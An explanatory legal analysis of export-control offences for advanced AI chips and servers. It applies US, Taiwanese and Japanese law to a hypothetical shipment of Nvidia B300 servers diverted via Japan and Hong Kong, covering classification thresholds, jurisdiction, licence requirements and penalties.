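# Export-control offences for advanced AI chips: transshipment and end-use law in Taiwan, Japan and other jurisdictions

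## What an export offence consists of, and why one country's ban is not another country's crime

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods out of a country without a permit. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) out of China. Many of those chips are shipped from or through other countries, each of which has its own export law, list of controlled goods and offences. A trader who sends a chip on to China can therefore break American rules without committing an export offence in the country where the trader acted.

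An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. An AI server is a computer built around several AI chips, usually eight, and sold as one unit. Nvidia lists its own eight-chip server, the DGX B300, as having 2.1 terabytes of GPU memory and a top speed of 144 quadrillion operations a second in four-bit arithmetic. According to Nvidia, the server weighs about 208 kilograms when packed with its power supplies, in a box a little over a metre high, so ten of them would be an ordinary air freight shipment.

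### The American restriction

The restriction began with a 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce office that administers export controls. The Bureau's reasons were mainly military. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, improve autonomous weapons, and refine the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also objected to the Chinese state's use of AI tools to monitor its citizens. Most applications for an export licence would face a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse them unless the applicant could persuade them otherwise.

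The US government has since eased the policy and then tightened it. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official gazette, introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. This applies only to exports from the United States, and the presumption of denial still covers the same chips when they are shipped to China from a third country. In November 2026 the Bureau added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not Taiwan or Japan. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Bureau saw an unacceptable risk of diversion in those five countries, meaning that goods could be sent to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared.

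In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security called its chip control "unilateral" and committed to replacing it if a multilateral regime adopted controls on the same technology. Such regimes are groups of governments that agree on common lists, which each member then writes into its own law. A unilateral control is not based on such an agreement, so other governments may copy it, ignore it or help to enforce it, but the American rule does not itself add advanced chips to a Taiwanese or Japanese list.

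### A test shipment, and the names for its legs

Suppose a dealer in Taiwan sells ten servers, each with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The sale is based on a written statement that names a data centre in Taiwan as the place of use. The buyer never uses them there and instead flies them to Japan, sends them on to Hong Kong and has them delivered in mainland China.

The later sections apply each country's law in turn to this test shipment to determine what each state on such a route could charge. The route is plausible, since Taiwanese investigators suspect that at least one real consignment of AI servers went to Japan and then Hong Kong, according to Jacobs in *Taiwan just busted an alleged Nvidia GPU smuggling ring*.

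Lawyers use several terms for the movement of goods, and the outcome of a case can depend on which of them a statute contains. An export is a shipment out of a country. A re-export is the export of a foreign-made or foreign-controlled item from a country that received it earlier. Transit is passage through a country without entering its market. Transshipment is the movement of goods to their destination through a third country, where carriers unload them and send them on. Transit and transshipment overlap. If handlers in Tokyo move a crate from one aircraft to another and it does not clear customs, the crate is both in transit through Japan and being transshipped.

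The American definitions are broader than the everyday ones. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a re-export is any shipment, from one foreign country to another, of an item that falls under American rules. The item need not pass through the United States on the way. Under the regulations, a re-export that will transit Japan on its way to China, for example, counts as a re-export to China. The regulations also cover in-country transfers, which are changes of end use or end user within a single foreign country.

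The same journey therefore has different names depending on whose law a lawyer opens:

| Leg of the test shipment | In the law of the place it leaves | In American rules |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer in Taiwan passes the servers to someone other than the declared user | A domestic sale; nothing has left Taiwan | An in-country transfer |
| Taiwan to Japan | An export from Taiwan | A re-export, and already one to China if China is the planned destination |
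| Japan to Hong Kong | A re-export if the servers entered the Japanese market; otherwise the end of a transit | A re-export to China |
| Hong Kong to mainland China | A re-export or the end of a transit, on the same test | A movement inside China |

American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the entries for Hong Kong follow from this. Goods that arrive in Hong Kong have therefore reached the forbidden destination before they cross into the mainland. A Japanese or Taiwanese prosecutor cannot assume that local law also treats Hong Kong as part of China.

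### The five parts of an offence

An export offence consists of a controlled item, a restricted destination or end user, a forbidden act, a state of mind, and a penalty. The prosecutor must prove the first four, and cannot bring a case at all unless the statute attaches a penalty to the conduct.

Governments usually identify the item through a control list, a list of goods and technology that need a permit to leave the country. The American rule of 2022 added two entries, 3A090 for advanced computing chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The second entry covers servers, which an exporter could otherwise argue are computers and not chips. Separate technical rules determine whether a particular model crosses the performance thresholds in such entries. An item can fall under American jurisdiction without needing a licence, because other provisions set the licence requirement according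 to what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

A restriction can apply to a place, a person or both. The 2022 rule required a licence for listed chips bound for China. It also tightened the controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the American entity list, which names organisations and persons to whom exports need a licence. The American presumption of denial also extends to buyers outside China if they or their parent companies are headquartered in China, so a server could go to a forbidden customer without entering the country. An AI server is not contraband in itself. The ten machines in the test shipment would have been lawful goods in the Taiwanese data centre that the statement named.

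The outcome of a case can depend on which word the statute uses for the forbidden act. If it punishes only "export", a defendant in the country of transit may argue that the goods never entered its market and so were never exported from it. The dealer in Taiwan may argue that the sale was domestic. Whether either defence succeeds depends on the wording of the local statute and how local courts read it, so the choice between "export", "re-export", "transit" and "transfer" deserves care from legislators.

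State of mind is a separate and often harder problem. In the test shipment, the person who supplied the false statement presumably knew it was false. The freight forwarder who booked the flight to Japan may have known nothing, or may have noticed something odd and asked no questions, and the airline saw only boxes. An offence that requires intent may cover only the person who supplied the statement, while one that requires only carelessness could also cover the forwarder.

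The 2022 rule tried to get round this difficulty in a related field. Existing American controls on the help that US persons may give to foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if the person knew of the forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, made it harder to tell which goods were for such uses. It therefore announced that certain support for advanced chip production in China would need a licence even where the supplier could not determine the precise end use. The authorities can then rely on facts that are easier to establish than the supplier's knowledge of the eventual use, such as what the supplier provided and where it went. Legislators could make offences involving AI servers easier to prove in a similar way, but the law would catch more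 innocent trade.

Penalties fall mainly into two groups, criminal and administrative. A criminal offence leads to prosecution, trial and possibly prison. For an administrative violation, the licensing authority may impose a fine or suspend the right to export, often with little or no proof of intent. The distinction also affects investigations, because police powers to search premises or detain suspects commonly depend on suspicion of a crime. Even if a report says that some conduct "is not a crime" in a country, the authorities may still be able to punish it administratively. Taiwan's government wants to make AI server exports to China clearly criminal, with prison terms of five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

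### Controls on goods and controls on uses

A list-based control requires a permit based on what the goods are and where they are going. An end-use control requires one based on how the goods will be used or who will use them. The 2022 rule used both methods. It put advanced chips on the control list and separately required a licence for certain goods intended for a supercomputer in China.

A catch-all control is an end-use control that covers goods absent from the control list. Governments need such controls because lists go out of date and ordinary goods can serve a weapons programme. A country that has not listed AI chips could use a catch-all control to restrict their export, but the control may be weak because end use is hard to prove. Prosecutors can show that a server contains eight B300 chips with a specification sheet and perhaps an engineer, but to prove how it is used they need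 evidence about a buyer in another country, whom investigators may never be able to question. If the buyer in mainland China is a commercial cloud company, a catch-all control that depends on military use may not cover the test shipment, although a list-based control would.

A list-based control misses a chip just under the threshold, no matter what the army buying it plans to do with it. An end-use control lets through even the most powerful chip if the paperwork lists a harmless user and nobody has reason to doubt it.

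### Whose law a court applies

Under its export regulations, the United States claims authority over American-origin items wherever they are, and over some foreign-made items. It can enforce these rules when its authorities can reach the people involved, and US prosecutors are pursuing several diversion cases, as Jacobs reports. Territoriality, in this context, means that a court in Taipei or Singapore applies its own country's statutes. If the test shipment breaches American rules, the court can punish the breach as an export offence only if a local statute also forbids the act.

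The American regulations treat US export rules and foreign law as separate. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters that complying with its rules does not excuse them from foreign law, or the reverse. The regulations also provide for American officials to investigate and check shipments abroad, though these officials cannot bring charges in the host country's courts. They are to consult other US agencies, act with due care in the host's jurisdiction and respect its laws as far as possible.

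As of October 2026, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, though its officials warn potential sellers that such shipments may violate American rules, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said in the same report that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge semiconductors to its own export-control list, which would make shipping restricted AI hardware to China an offence under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act. He expected some of the measures to correspond to American ones, but Taiwanese courts would still apply Taiwanese law, with any gaps and exceptions Taiwanese officials leave in it. The decision to copy an American ban is also political. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) noted in June that the plan risks a rebuke from Beijing.

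Without a direct offence, prosecutors fall back on general crimes. Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung have detained three people on suspicion of falsifying export documents, and Singapore has also relied on general fraud and trade laws, as Jacobs describes. These charges all require a falsehood: forgery requires a false document, fraud requires someone the defendant deceived, and a customs offence requires a false declaration. In the test shipment, at least the statement naming the Taiwanese data centre may qualify. The customs papers are less likely to, because a declaration that the servers are flying to Japan is true, though incomplete.

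If the buyer makes no promise about where the servers will stay and declares each leg of the journey accurately, a prosecutor who has only forgery, fraud and customs law to work with may find nothing to charge. The chips still arrive in mainland China, and the breach of American rules is the same.

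## Deciding whether a chip or server is a controlled item

An exporter classifies an item by comparing its technical features with the entries on a control list. A prosecutor later makes the same comparison, and cannot charge a list-based offence if no entry fits. For AI servers, the result depends on which kind of arithmetic an entry measures. The American entries count the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. An older entry for computers, found on many national lists, counts only the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation. Nvidia's newest servers are much slower at high-precision arithmetic than the ones they replaced.

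American and European lists share a numbering system in which the digit 3 stands for electronics, 4 for computers, and the letter A for equipment. The older entry, 4A003, therefore covers a type of computer.

### The American test for a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full text of 3A090. A chip belongs in the top tier, 3A090.a, if it has either a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more. The November 2026 rule changed the destinations and presumptions attached to the entry, but Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes includes no new performance threshold.

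The two measures have these definitions:

- TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

MacTOPS is the theoretical number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula contains a 2. The formula's result is therefore the advertised rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. A chip reaches 4,800 at 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest counts.

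Many AI chips can skip zeros in a table of numbers, and manufacturers often advertise the faster "sparse" rate that results. The American definition uses the "dense" rate, which is the rate without skipping zeros, so an advertised sparse rate has to be corrected.

For the H100 version used in eight-chip servers, Nvidia publishes a dense rate of about 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and about half that at 16 bits. Either rate gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. For an eight-chip B300 server, Nvidia advertises a sparse rate of 144 quadrillion operations a second at 4 bits. The dense rate is 108 quadrillion, or 13,500 trillion per chip, which gives each chip a TPP of 54,000. Its TPP at 8 bits is about 36,000, so the higher 4-bit figure applies.

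The second measure is density, which is TPP divided by the applicable die area. That area is the total for all logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made with non-planar, or three-dimensional, transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. The B300 has two dies, and current chipmaking machines cannot print one larger than about 858 square millimetres, so its density is at least 31. The density test is unnecessary for both chips because each has a TPP above 4,800.

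The density test is for smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Suppose a data-centre chip has a TPP of 2,000. On a 300-square-millimetre die, its density is 6.7, which puts it in the top tier. On 500 square millimetres, its density is 4, which puts it in the second tier, 3A090.b. That tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. On 800 square millimetres, its density is 2.5, and it falls in neither tier. A designer can therefore keep a chip outside the entry by spreading the same performance over a larger die, which makes each chip more expensive.

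A chip's intended market also affects its classification. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is outside both tiers if its maker did not design or market it for data centres. This excludes most gaming hardware, but it makes classification depend on sales material. The exclusion does not apply above 4,800, though licence exceptions may still apply.

### From the chip to the server

Entry 4A090 sets no separate performance threshold for servers, so a single B300 is enough to make a server controlled. The test shipment of ten servers, each with eight B300s, is therefore controlled under American rules whether the dealer sends the servers together or one at a time.

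Some servers are classified under another entry because they have a further function, such as encryption. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries to cover them. It had previously relied on a general phrase about any other listed item that met or exceeded the limits of 3A090 or 4A090. The new paragraphs identify the entries concerned so that an exporter can find the right code, and a prosecutor should also use that code when drafting a charge.

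Proving the classification is fairly easy when the chip is a known model. The American definition uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its product literature, so nobody has to measure it on a seized chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed the policy on the H200 and similar chips, requires more proof. An exporter who seeks case-by-case review must have an independent American laboratory confirm the chips' capabilities, though the laboratory may test a sample.

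That relaxation also created a second TPP threshold, since it applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The B300's TPP is more than twice the 21,000 limit, so the presumption of denial still applies to it. A drafter who copies the American numbers should distinguish the two TPP thresholds, because 4,800 determines whether a chip is on the list and 21,000 affects only how officials treat an application.

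For chips that have no public data sheet, American officials rely on a presumption that certain advanced logic chips shipped by a chip factory or packaging company belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centres. The company can rebut this with figures from an approved or authorised designer or, in some cases, by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A buyer's statement is not enough. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption for some designers. The presumption binds only the factories and packaging companies, so a prosecutor could not use it against the dealer in the test shipment.

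### The older measure, and why a faster server can fall below it

Most governments took their computer controls, which were not written with AI in mind, from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a regime of some forty governments for arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). In December 2005 its members adopted a new measure of computer speed, adjusted peak performance (APP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought into American law.

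APP counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The earlier formula also counted operations on shorter numbers, which are the ones AI chips now do best. The classifier multiplies each processor's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by a weight that depends on the type of processor, then adds up the results. The total is the computer's APP, in weighted teraflops (WT).

A 64-bit measure made sense for the computers that governments worried about at the time. Simulations of weather, aircraft or nuclear explosions need high precision because small rounding errors build up over many steps. AI models can work with less precise numbers, and in the B300 Nvidia gave up most of the 64-bit capacity to make room for 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia lists about 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second for a whole B300 server, compared with 272 trillion for eight H100s (34 trillion each).

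The limit in entry 4A003 has changed several times, so anyone classifying a server needs the figure in force on the day of shipment. One version in British law sets it at 29 WT. A 2023 rule in the Federal Register carried out further Wassenaar decisions of December 2021 and revised a licence exception based on APP. The comparison below uses 29 WT and, for illustration, a weight of 0.3. The results are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications and are not official classifications.

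| | Eight-chip H100 server | Eight-chip B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of each chip | About 15,800 | 54,000 |
| Against the 3A090.a limit of 4,800 | Above | Above |
| 64-bit operations a second, all eight chips | 272 trillion | About 10 trillion |
| APP at a weight of 0.3 | 82 WT | 3 WT |
| Against a 4A003 limit of 29 WT | Above | Below |

On these figures, the newer B300 server falls below the 29 WT limit and the older H100 server exceeds it, even though the B300 server has more than three times the TPP. The result does not depend much on the assumptions. Even at a full weight of 1, the eight B300 chips reach 10 WT. The H100 server would fall below 29 WT only if its weight were less than about 0.11, and at the illustrative weight it exceeds any limit up to about 80 WT. Nvidia also lists a 64-bit rate about twice as high for the H100's specialised matrix units, and using that rate would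 widen the gap.

The table leaves out each server's central processors, which also count towards APP. An exporter would have to include them before relying on the B300 result, especially if the applicable weight is high.

In a country whose list contains 4A003 but nothing like 3A090, the ten B300 servers in the test shipment would probably fall outside the computer entry, while ten of the older H100 servers would need a permit. Other entries could still apply. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the American list in 2008, required exporters to also check computers with telecommunications or local-network functions against the telecommunications entries. The exporter has to rule out those entries before treating the server as unlisted.

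### Why the common list has no AI chip entry

The Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new entry. Russia is a member. Western governments have restricted its supply of chips since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and it has little reason to approve a control that would make those restrictions more uniform. The group keeps its deliberations confidential, however, so a Russian veto of an AI chip entry can only be inferred. Other members may also object. The American control mainly targets China, while a Wassenaar entry covers goods whatever their destination, and members that sell chips or servers might not want to license them everywhere.

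Members can still add their own entries. The European Union did so in its 2025 update of the list of dual-use goods, Delegated Regulation 2025/2003. According to ESU (2025), a research unit at the University of Liège, the update covers risks that the EU's member states accepted but on which the multilateral groups could not agree unanimously. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* explains that the additions form a separate "500 series" of EU-only controls, in force since 15 November 2025. A 500-series number therefore shows that an entry has no Wassenaar counterpart.

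The update includes advanced computing circuits, but this does not establish that it covers the B300. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* both give field programmable logic devices as the example. Buyers can rearrange the circuits in these chips after manufacture, whereas the B300 is a graphics processor with fixed circuits. The American entry names graphics processors and programmable devices separately, so the presence of one in a list is only weak evidence that the list includes the other. A European exporter would have to compare the B300 with the technical parameters in the new entry.

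Pillsbury expects the United Kingdom to adopt similar controls, which would raise the same question there. The answer is clearer in Taiwan. In *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*, 呂 reports that law professor Lin Ching-fu told a legislative hearing that Taiwan's control list has no equivalent of 3A090.

### Who should set the threshold

A numerical threshold in a statute gives traders certainty, because they can do the calculation before they ship and a court can repeat it. But the threshold can become outdated as computers get faster, since legislatures act slowly. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), which preceded the Bureau of Industry and Security, raised an American computer limit more than fourfold, from 6,500 to 28,000 million theoretical operations a second. After the change to APP, the 2008 limit in *Category 4* was 0.75 WT, and the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the APP limit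 again after a Wassenaar meeting in December 2009. The British limit is 29 WT, almost forty times the 2008 figure.

Raising a limit is easy, but no limit works well if the measure is out of date, as APP is for AI servers. To cover the B300 server at a weight of 0.3, a government would have to lower its limit to about 3 WT. A workstation with a single H100 would then have three times the limit, and many ordinary scientific computers might exceed it too.

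The alternative is to let a ministry define the items by notice, much as American law does. Congress authorised a list of controlled items in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Bureau sets the parameters, which it can change without prior notice or public comment. It did so in October 2023, replacing the year-old parameters of 3A090 with simpler ones. The original parameters had also counted the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, and Nvidia had responded by making models with slower connections for China. A legislature would have struggled to close that loophole within a year, but exporters also had little chance to plan for the change.

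Taiwan's legislators face the same choice. One bill would write certain integrated circuits into the Foreign Trade Act itself. According to 呂, Lin preferred a wider ministerial notice under the existing Article 13, but warned that officials may already exceed their statutory authority when they use multilateral lists to control software and technology. If a notice goes further than the statute allows, a defendant can challenge the list without disputing the facts of the shipment.

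For AI chips, a notice with numerical limits under a clearly worded statutory power seems the better choice. Naming products would be simpler for freight forwarders, but each new model would remain uncontrolled until the ministry added it. A notice that uses TPP should also adopt the American counting rules. Without them, a B300's TPP could be calculated as 36,000 at 8 bits, 54,000 at 4 bits or 72,000 using the sparse figure in Nvidia's advertising. All three exceed the 4,800 limit, but a chip nearer the limit could be above or below it depending on the method used.

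## The American rules that follow a chip abroad

The ten B300 servers in the test shipment meet the American technical definition wherever they are. To prove that moving them broke American law, a prosecutor must also show that the US regulations apply to goods in Taiwan or Japan, and that the particular movement needed a licence. Jurisdiction is easy to establish for Nvidia's chips, but the need for a licence is harder to prove because an honest sale of the same servers to a Taiwanese or Japanese data centre does not require one.

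### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under American rules

The US Export Administration Regulations cover only items that are "subject to" them. These include goods inside the United States and American-origin goods anywhere. A foreign-made product can also be covered if it contains more than a set share of controlled American parts, or if its maker used specified American technology to produce it. The provision on American technology, known as the foreign direct product rule, matters most for AI servers because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan.

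Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that such a rule can bring a product made entirely abroad under American jurisdiction, even if it has no American parts and never enters the United States. The product's link to the United States may be an American design, American design software or factory equipment designed there.

The regulations contain several versions of the rule, each with its own list of technologies and products. The version for AI chips is in section 734.9(h) and covers items that meet the tests in 3A090 and 4A090. A B300 has more than one of the necessary links to American technology, since Nvidia designs its chips with American software and TSMC's factories use American equipment. A chip designed by a Chinese company and made on non-American equipment would be a harder case.

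The rule used to depend partly on the customer. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the October 2023 version, which applied worldwide when a chip was for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule now applies worldwide, and the November 2026 changes did not alter that, according to Morrison Foerster. A B300 in Taiwan is therefore subject to the American regulations even if a Taiwanese data centre orders and keeps it.

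National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the same rule, a foreign-made chip stays subject to the American regulations after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board or server. The dealer in the test shipment therefore could not avoid American jurisdiction by arguing that assembly in Taiwan had made the chips part of a Taiwanese product, nor could a Japanese reseller by arguing that they had become Japanese stock.

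### Which destinations need a licence

The current destination rules come from an interim final rule, which took effect immediately on 19 November 2026, although the government is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule's text rarely uses the term "AI" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about issuing it.

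The November rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the trained parameters of some AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, so exporters could not easily tell which parts still mattered. The November rule removed the country tiers, the control on AI models and several related licence exceptions.

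The destination requirement now covers most countries in three American lists, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The other two add countries such as Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. The new requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and the United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement. Taiwan and Japan are on none of these lists. Nobody needs an American licence to move the ten servers from Taiwan to Japan if a Japanese company is the real customer and will use them there.

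The licence requirement for the five diversion-risk countries does not apply if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. A smuggler might therefore present a front company as the subsidiary of an American business. Exporters that use this exclusion must report each month on the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The reports would create a record of the smuggler's claim, but the National Law Review's list of required details does not include serial numbers, so an investigator who found a server in China would have to match it to a report by other means.

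Other buyers in those countries need a licence. American officials judge each application individually, considering how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with the Bureau on enforcement. Most licence exceptions are unavailable, although one for companies that manufacture advanced computing products still applies in some cases. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the office of the president's national security adviser, so Taiwan and Japan could be added.

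For the United Arab Emirates, the exception covers transactions in which all parties belong to a group that American officials have approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Other licence applications carry a presumption of approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased controls on the country in July, and the November rule refers to that change to determine when a licence is needed. Emirati buyers are therefore much better placed than Singaporean ones, although both countries are trading hubs.

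The destination rules also change what investigators have to prove. Suppose the buyer in the test shipment sends the servers from Taiwan to a locally owned company in Singapore. Since 19 November, the government has been able to prove a violation by showing that the servers went there without a licence, whatever the buyer planned to do next. If the servers go to Japan instead, it has to prove that China was already the planned destination or that a company headquartered in China was behind the deal.

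The November rule lets some shipments already under way when it was published continue under the earlier rules if they finish within 30 days. This could help a seller who was shipping servers to a Singaporean customer, but not one who was shipping them to China, because that shipment already needed a licence under the earlier rules.

### Goods "for an entity" headquartered in China

American licence requirements for advanced chips depend on who the chips are for as well as where they are going. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for any destination if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

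The AI Diffusion Rule made this less clear by moving the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system, which the Bureau then decided not to enforce. Some exporters asked whether they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau answered that they did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement had applied since 17 November 2023, and the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had not suspended it.

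In November the Bureau interpreted the word "for" more broadly. In its explanation of the new rule, which Holland & Knight quote, the Bureau states that the 2023 control has always covered more than cases in which the Chinese company receives or uses the hardware. It also applies when that company buys the hardware, "directly or indirectly", or is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre's computing capacity. "Primary" means more than half of the total. The Bureau told companies that had interpreted the control more narrowly to report their violations voluntarily.

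The part about purchasers matters most for the test shipment. On this reading, if a Chinese company pays a Taiwanese front company to buy the ten servers, the dealer needs an American licence even to deliver them within Taiwan. If the Taiwanese buyer acts alone and finds a Chinese customer only months later, the original sale did not need a licence. The violation occurs when the buyer ships the servers towards China or hands them to someone acting for the Chinese customer. Payment records and the dates of messages between the parties could therefore determine whether the dealer is liable or only the buyer.

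Lawyers have objected mainly to the part about remote users. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) argues that the Bureau is applying a new prohibition retroactively, because the 2023 rule did not expressly cover computing power delivered as a service. WilmerHale quote earlier Bureau advice telling companies that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's claims about past data-centre deals contestable. The section on remote use covers these deals and the separate data-centre control in the November rule.

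The objection is weaker when a front company buys hardware on a Chinese company's behalf. In ordinary English, such a purchase is "for" the Chinese company, and the Bureau's earlier advice on computing services does not concern hardware sales. A defendant charged over a sale made before November 2026 could still argue that the rule was unclear, and a jury might accept that the defendant did not knowingly break it.

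The results for the test shipment and some variations are as follows:

| Movement of the servers | American licence? | Main fact to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery to a Taiwanese-owned data centre that keeps them | No | None |
| Delivery in Taiwan to a front company buying for a Chinese one | Yes, on the Bureau's reading | The Chinese company was the real purchaser |
| Taiwan to Japan, on the way to China | Yes, as a re-export to China | China was the planned destination |
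| Taiwan to a locally owned company in Singapore | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | The servers went to Singapore |
| Japan to Hong Kong | Yes, as a re-export to China | The servers went to Hong Kong |
| Hong Kong to the mainland | Yes, if the end user or end use changes | The change of user or use |

The freight forwarder who books the flight to Japan can also be liable. The American regulations forbid anyone to transport, store, finance or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately ignores the facts. A forwarder who saw a Hong Kong delivery address in an email and booked the flight to Tokyo without asking about it would be at risk, but one who saw only a Tokyo address and ordinary invoices probably would not be.

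### Selling to China with a licence

American policy on direct sales to China now depends on the chip. The November rule kept the January 2026 relaxation for the H200 and less powerful chips, so officials still review those applications case by case. Applications to sell China any other advanced chip, including the B300, still face a presumption of denial, as A&O Shearman explains.

The January rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case review only if total shipments of a product to China and Macau do not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. A manufacturer that supplies 400,000 chips of one model to American users may therefore send no more than 200,000 to China and Macau. The exporter must also show that the sales will not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. The buyer in China must check its own customers and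 prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

If the test shipment contained H200 servers instead, the defendant would probably argue that Washington allows these chips into China. That argument fails legally because the defendant had no licence and the relaxed rule covers only exports from the United States. It might still affect the sentence, or how serious a Taiwanese or Japanese official considers the case.

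The legal channel may also reduce demand for smuggled H200s if American officials approve enough licences. It would have less effect on smuggling of the B300, which Chinese buyers are unlikely to obtain legally.

### Controls on the factories that make the chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might instead design its own and ask a factory in Taiwan to make them, perhaps through a designer registered in another country. The January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to prevent this by requiring chip factories, and the packaging companies that mount, connect and test finished chips, to check whose designs they were handling.

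The November rule removed two of the ways to rebut the 2025 rule's presumption that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a. The change applies to designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five diversion-risk countries. Such a designer generally needs "approved" or "authorized" status. The National Law Review points out that the designer's location and its parent's are separate tests, so a factory has to check both.

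Another provision requires a licence when a factory or packaging company supplies certain top-tier chips for a designer that is neither authorised nor approved by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. It applies whatever the destination, so even a transfer between two companies in Taiwan could need an American licence. The law firm Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in countries such as Israel, because they cannot qualify as authorised and need the Bureau's approval.

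Approval takes time, and in April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for applications to 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant may count as authorised for 180 days. Applicants from ineligible countries cannot safely rely on this temporary status in place of approval, because of the November limits on authorised status.

The factory controls let the United States restrict supply before a dealer becomes involved. Only a few factories can make these chips, and they depend on American equipment and customers, so the Bureau can pressure them much more easily than it can pressure a small trading company. The controls do not strengthen a case about the test shipment, because its chips are finished Nvidia products.

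### Penalties, and the difficulty of imposing them abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides criminal and civil penalties. A person who wilfully violates the regulations, or wilfully attempts or conspires to do so, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. "Wilfully" generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, even if they did not know which regulation it broke. A court can also order a convicted defendant to forfeit the goods and the proceeds.

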